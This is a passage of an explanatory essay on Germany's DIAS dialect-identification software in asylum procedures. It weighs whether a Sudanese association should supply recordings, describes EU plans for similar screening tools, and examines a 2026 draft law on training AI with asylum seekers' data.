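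Suppose BAMF asked a Sudanese association in Berlin to recruit a thousand speakers. Their recordings would probably keep the test from wrongly contradicting many truthful Sudanese applicants, and since BAMF tests Sudanese people anyway, refusing would leave the present errors in place. But the association would also be strengthening a test that officials use against people like its members. A better model would catch more false claims. Some members may welcome that, but others may not, if they know people who lied because they saw no other way to safety. A better model would also encourage officials to trust the software, which would make life harder for the Sudanese applicants it still got wrong, such as those who grew up in Cairo. The association could hardly prevent the government from later using the model for another purpose, such as deciding where to deport someone.

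The association could offer a smaller collection on condition that BAMF use it only to test DIAS. That would show how often DIAS fails Sudanese speakers without making it better at recognising them. If the error rate were high, BAMF could stop testing Sudanese applicants, as it did with Pashto speakers. The association would need an independent body to hold the recordings and publish the results, since BAMF has an interest in training DIAS on the recordings.

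### Other European states and the position in 2026

Germany is still the only European country that uses such software on asylum seekers, but others are interested. In 2022 the European Union Agency for Asylum found that Switzerland and seven member states, including Germany, used language analysis, generally by human experts. Six more were considering it. BAMF has run a pilot project on cooperation in language analysis with eight countries, including Austria, Sweden and Greece. It demonstrated DIAS in Norway and Switzerland, and sent anonymised recordings to the Netherlands for linguists to examine. The German government said the project was not meant to gather training data.

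In 2023 the EU agency announced its own plan to build, over ten years, a common platform with automatic language detection and a pool of human analysts. Manzotti expects the software to resemble DIAS and to be used in the screening that the EU's new asylum rules require. These rules began to apply in June 2026 and allow at most seven days for screening at the border. Applicants from countries whose citizens rarely get protection then go into a faster procedure with fewer safeguards. A dialect result could therefore help decide which procedure someone faces before an expert has time to check it. The screening rules do not mention language analysis, so this is a forecast.

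In Germany, DIAS still covers five Arabic dialects, Persian and Dari. BAMF told Beck that linguists last properly checked the training data in 2023 and that it has bought no new recordings for training.

The dialect test may soon have another source of data. The Bundesministerium des Innern's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026), a draft law that the interior ministry prepared in June, would let the authorities train AI systems on personal data they have collected from asylum seekers. The wording is broad enough to cover voice recordings. The ministry concedes that this is a new use of data that people gave for their own cases, but argues that it intrudes little on them because training a system involves no decision about any individual. Authorities could use only the data they need, and would have to set a deletion period and prevent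 discriminatory algorithms. The section on training does not exclude biometric data, although a separate section on analysing past decisions excludes them wherever it is practical to separate them.

Applicants' recordings would be far more representative than purchased ones, since they come from the people BAMF tests, speaking on the same telephones. But BAMF would need to know where each speaker really came from. If it relied on past decisions for this, and DIAS had influenced some of them, the new version would be trained on the old version's mistakes. The draft does not make training depend on applicants' consent, so BAMF would not have to ask the applicants or the Sudanese association for permission.
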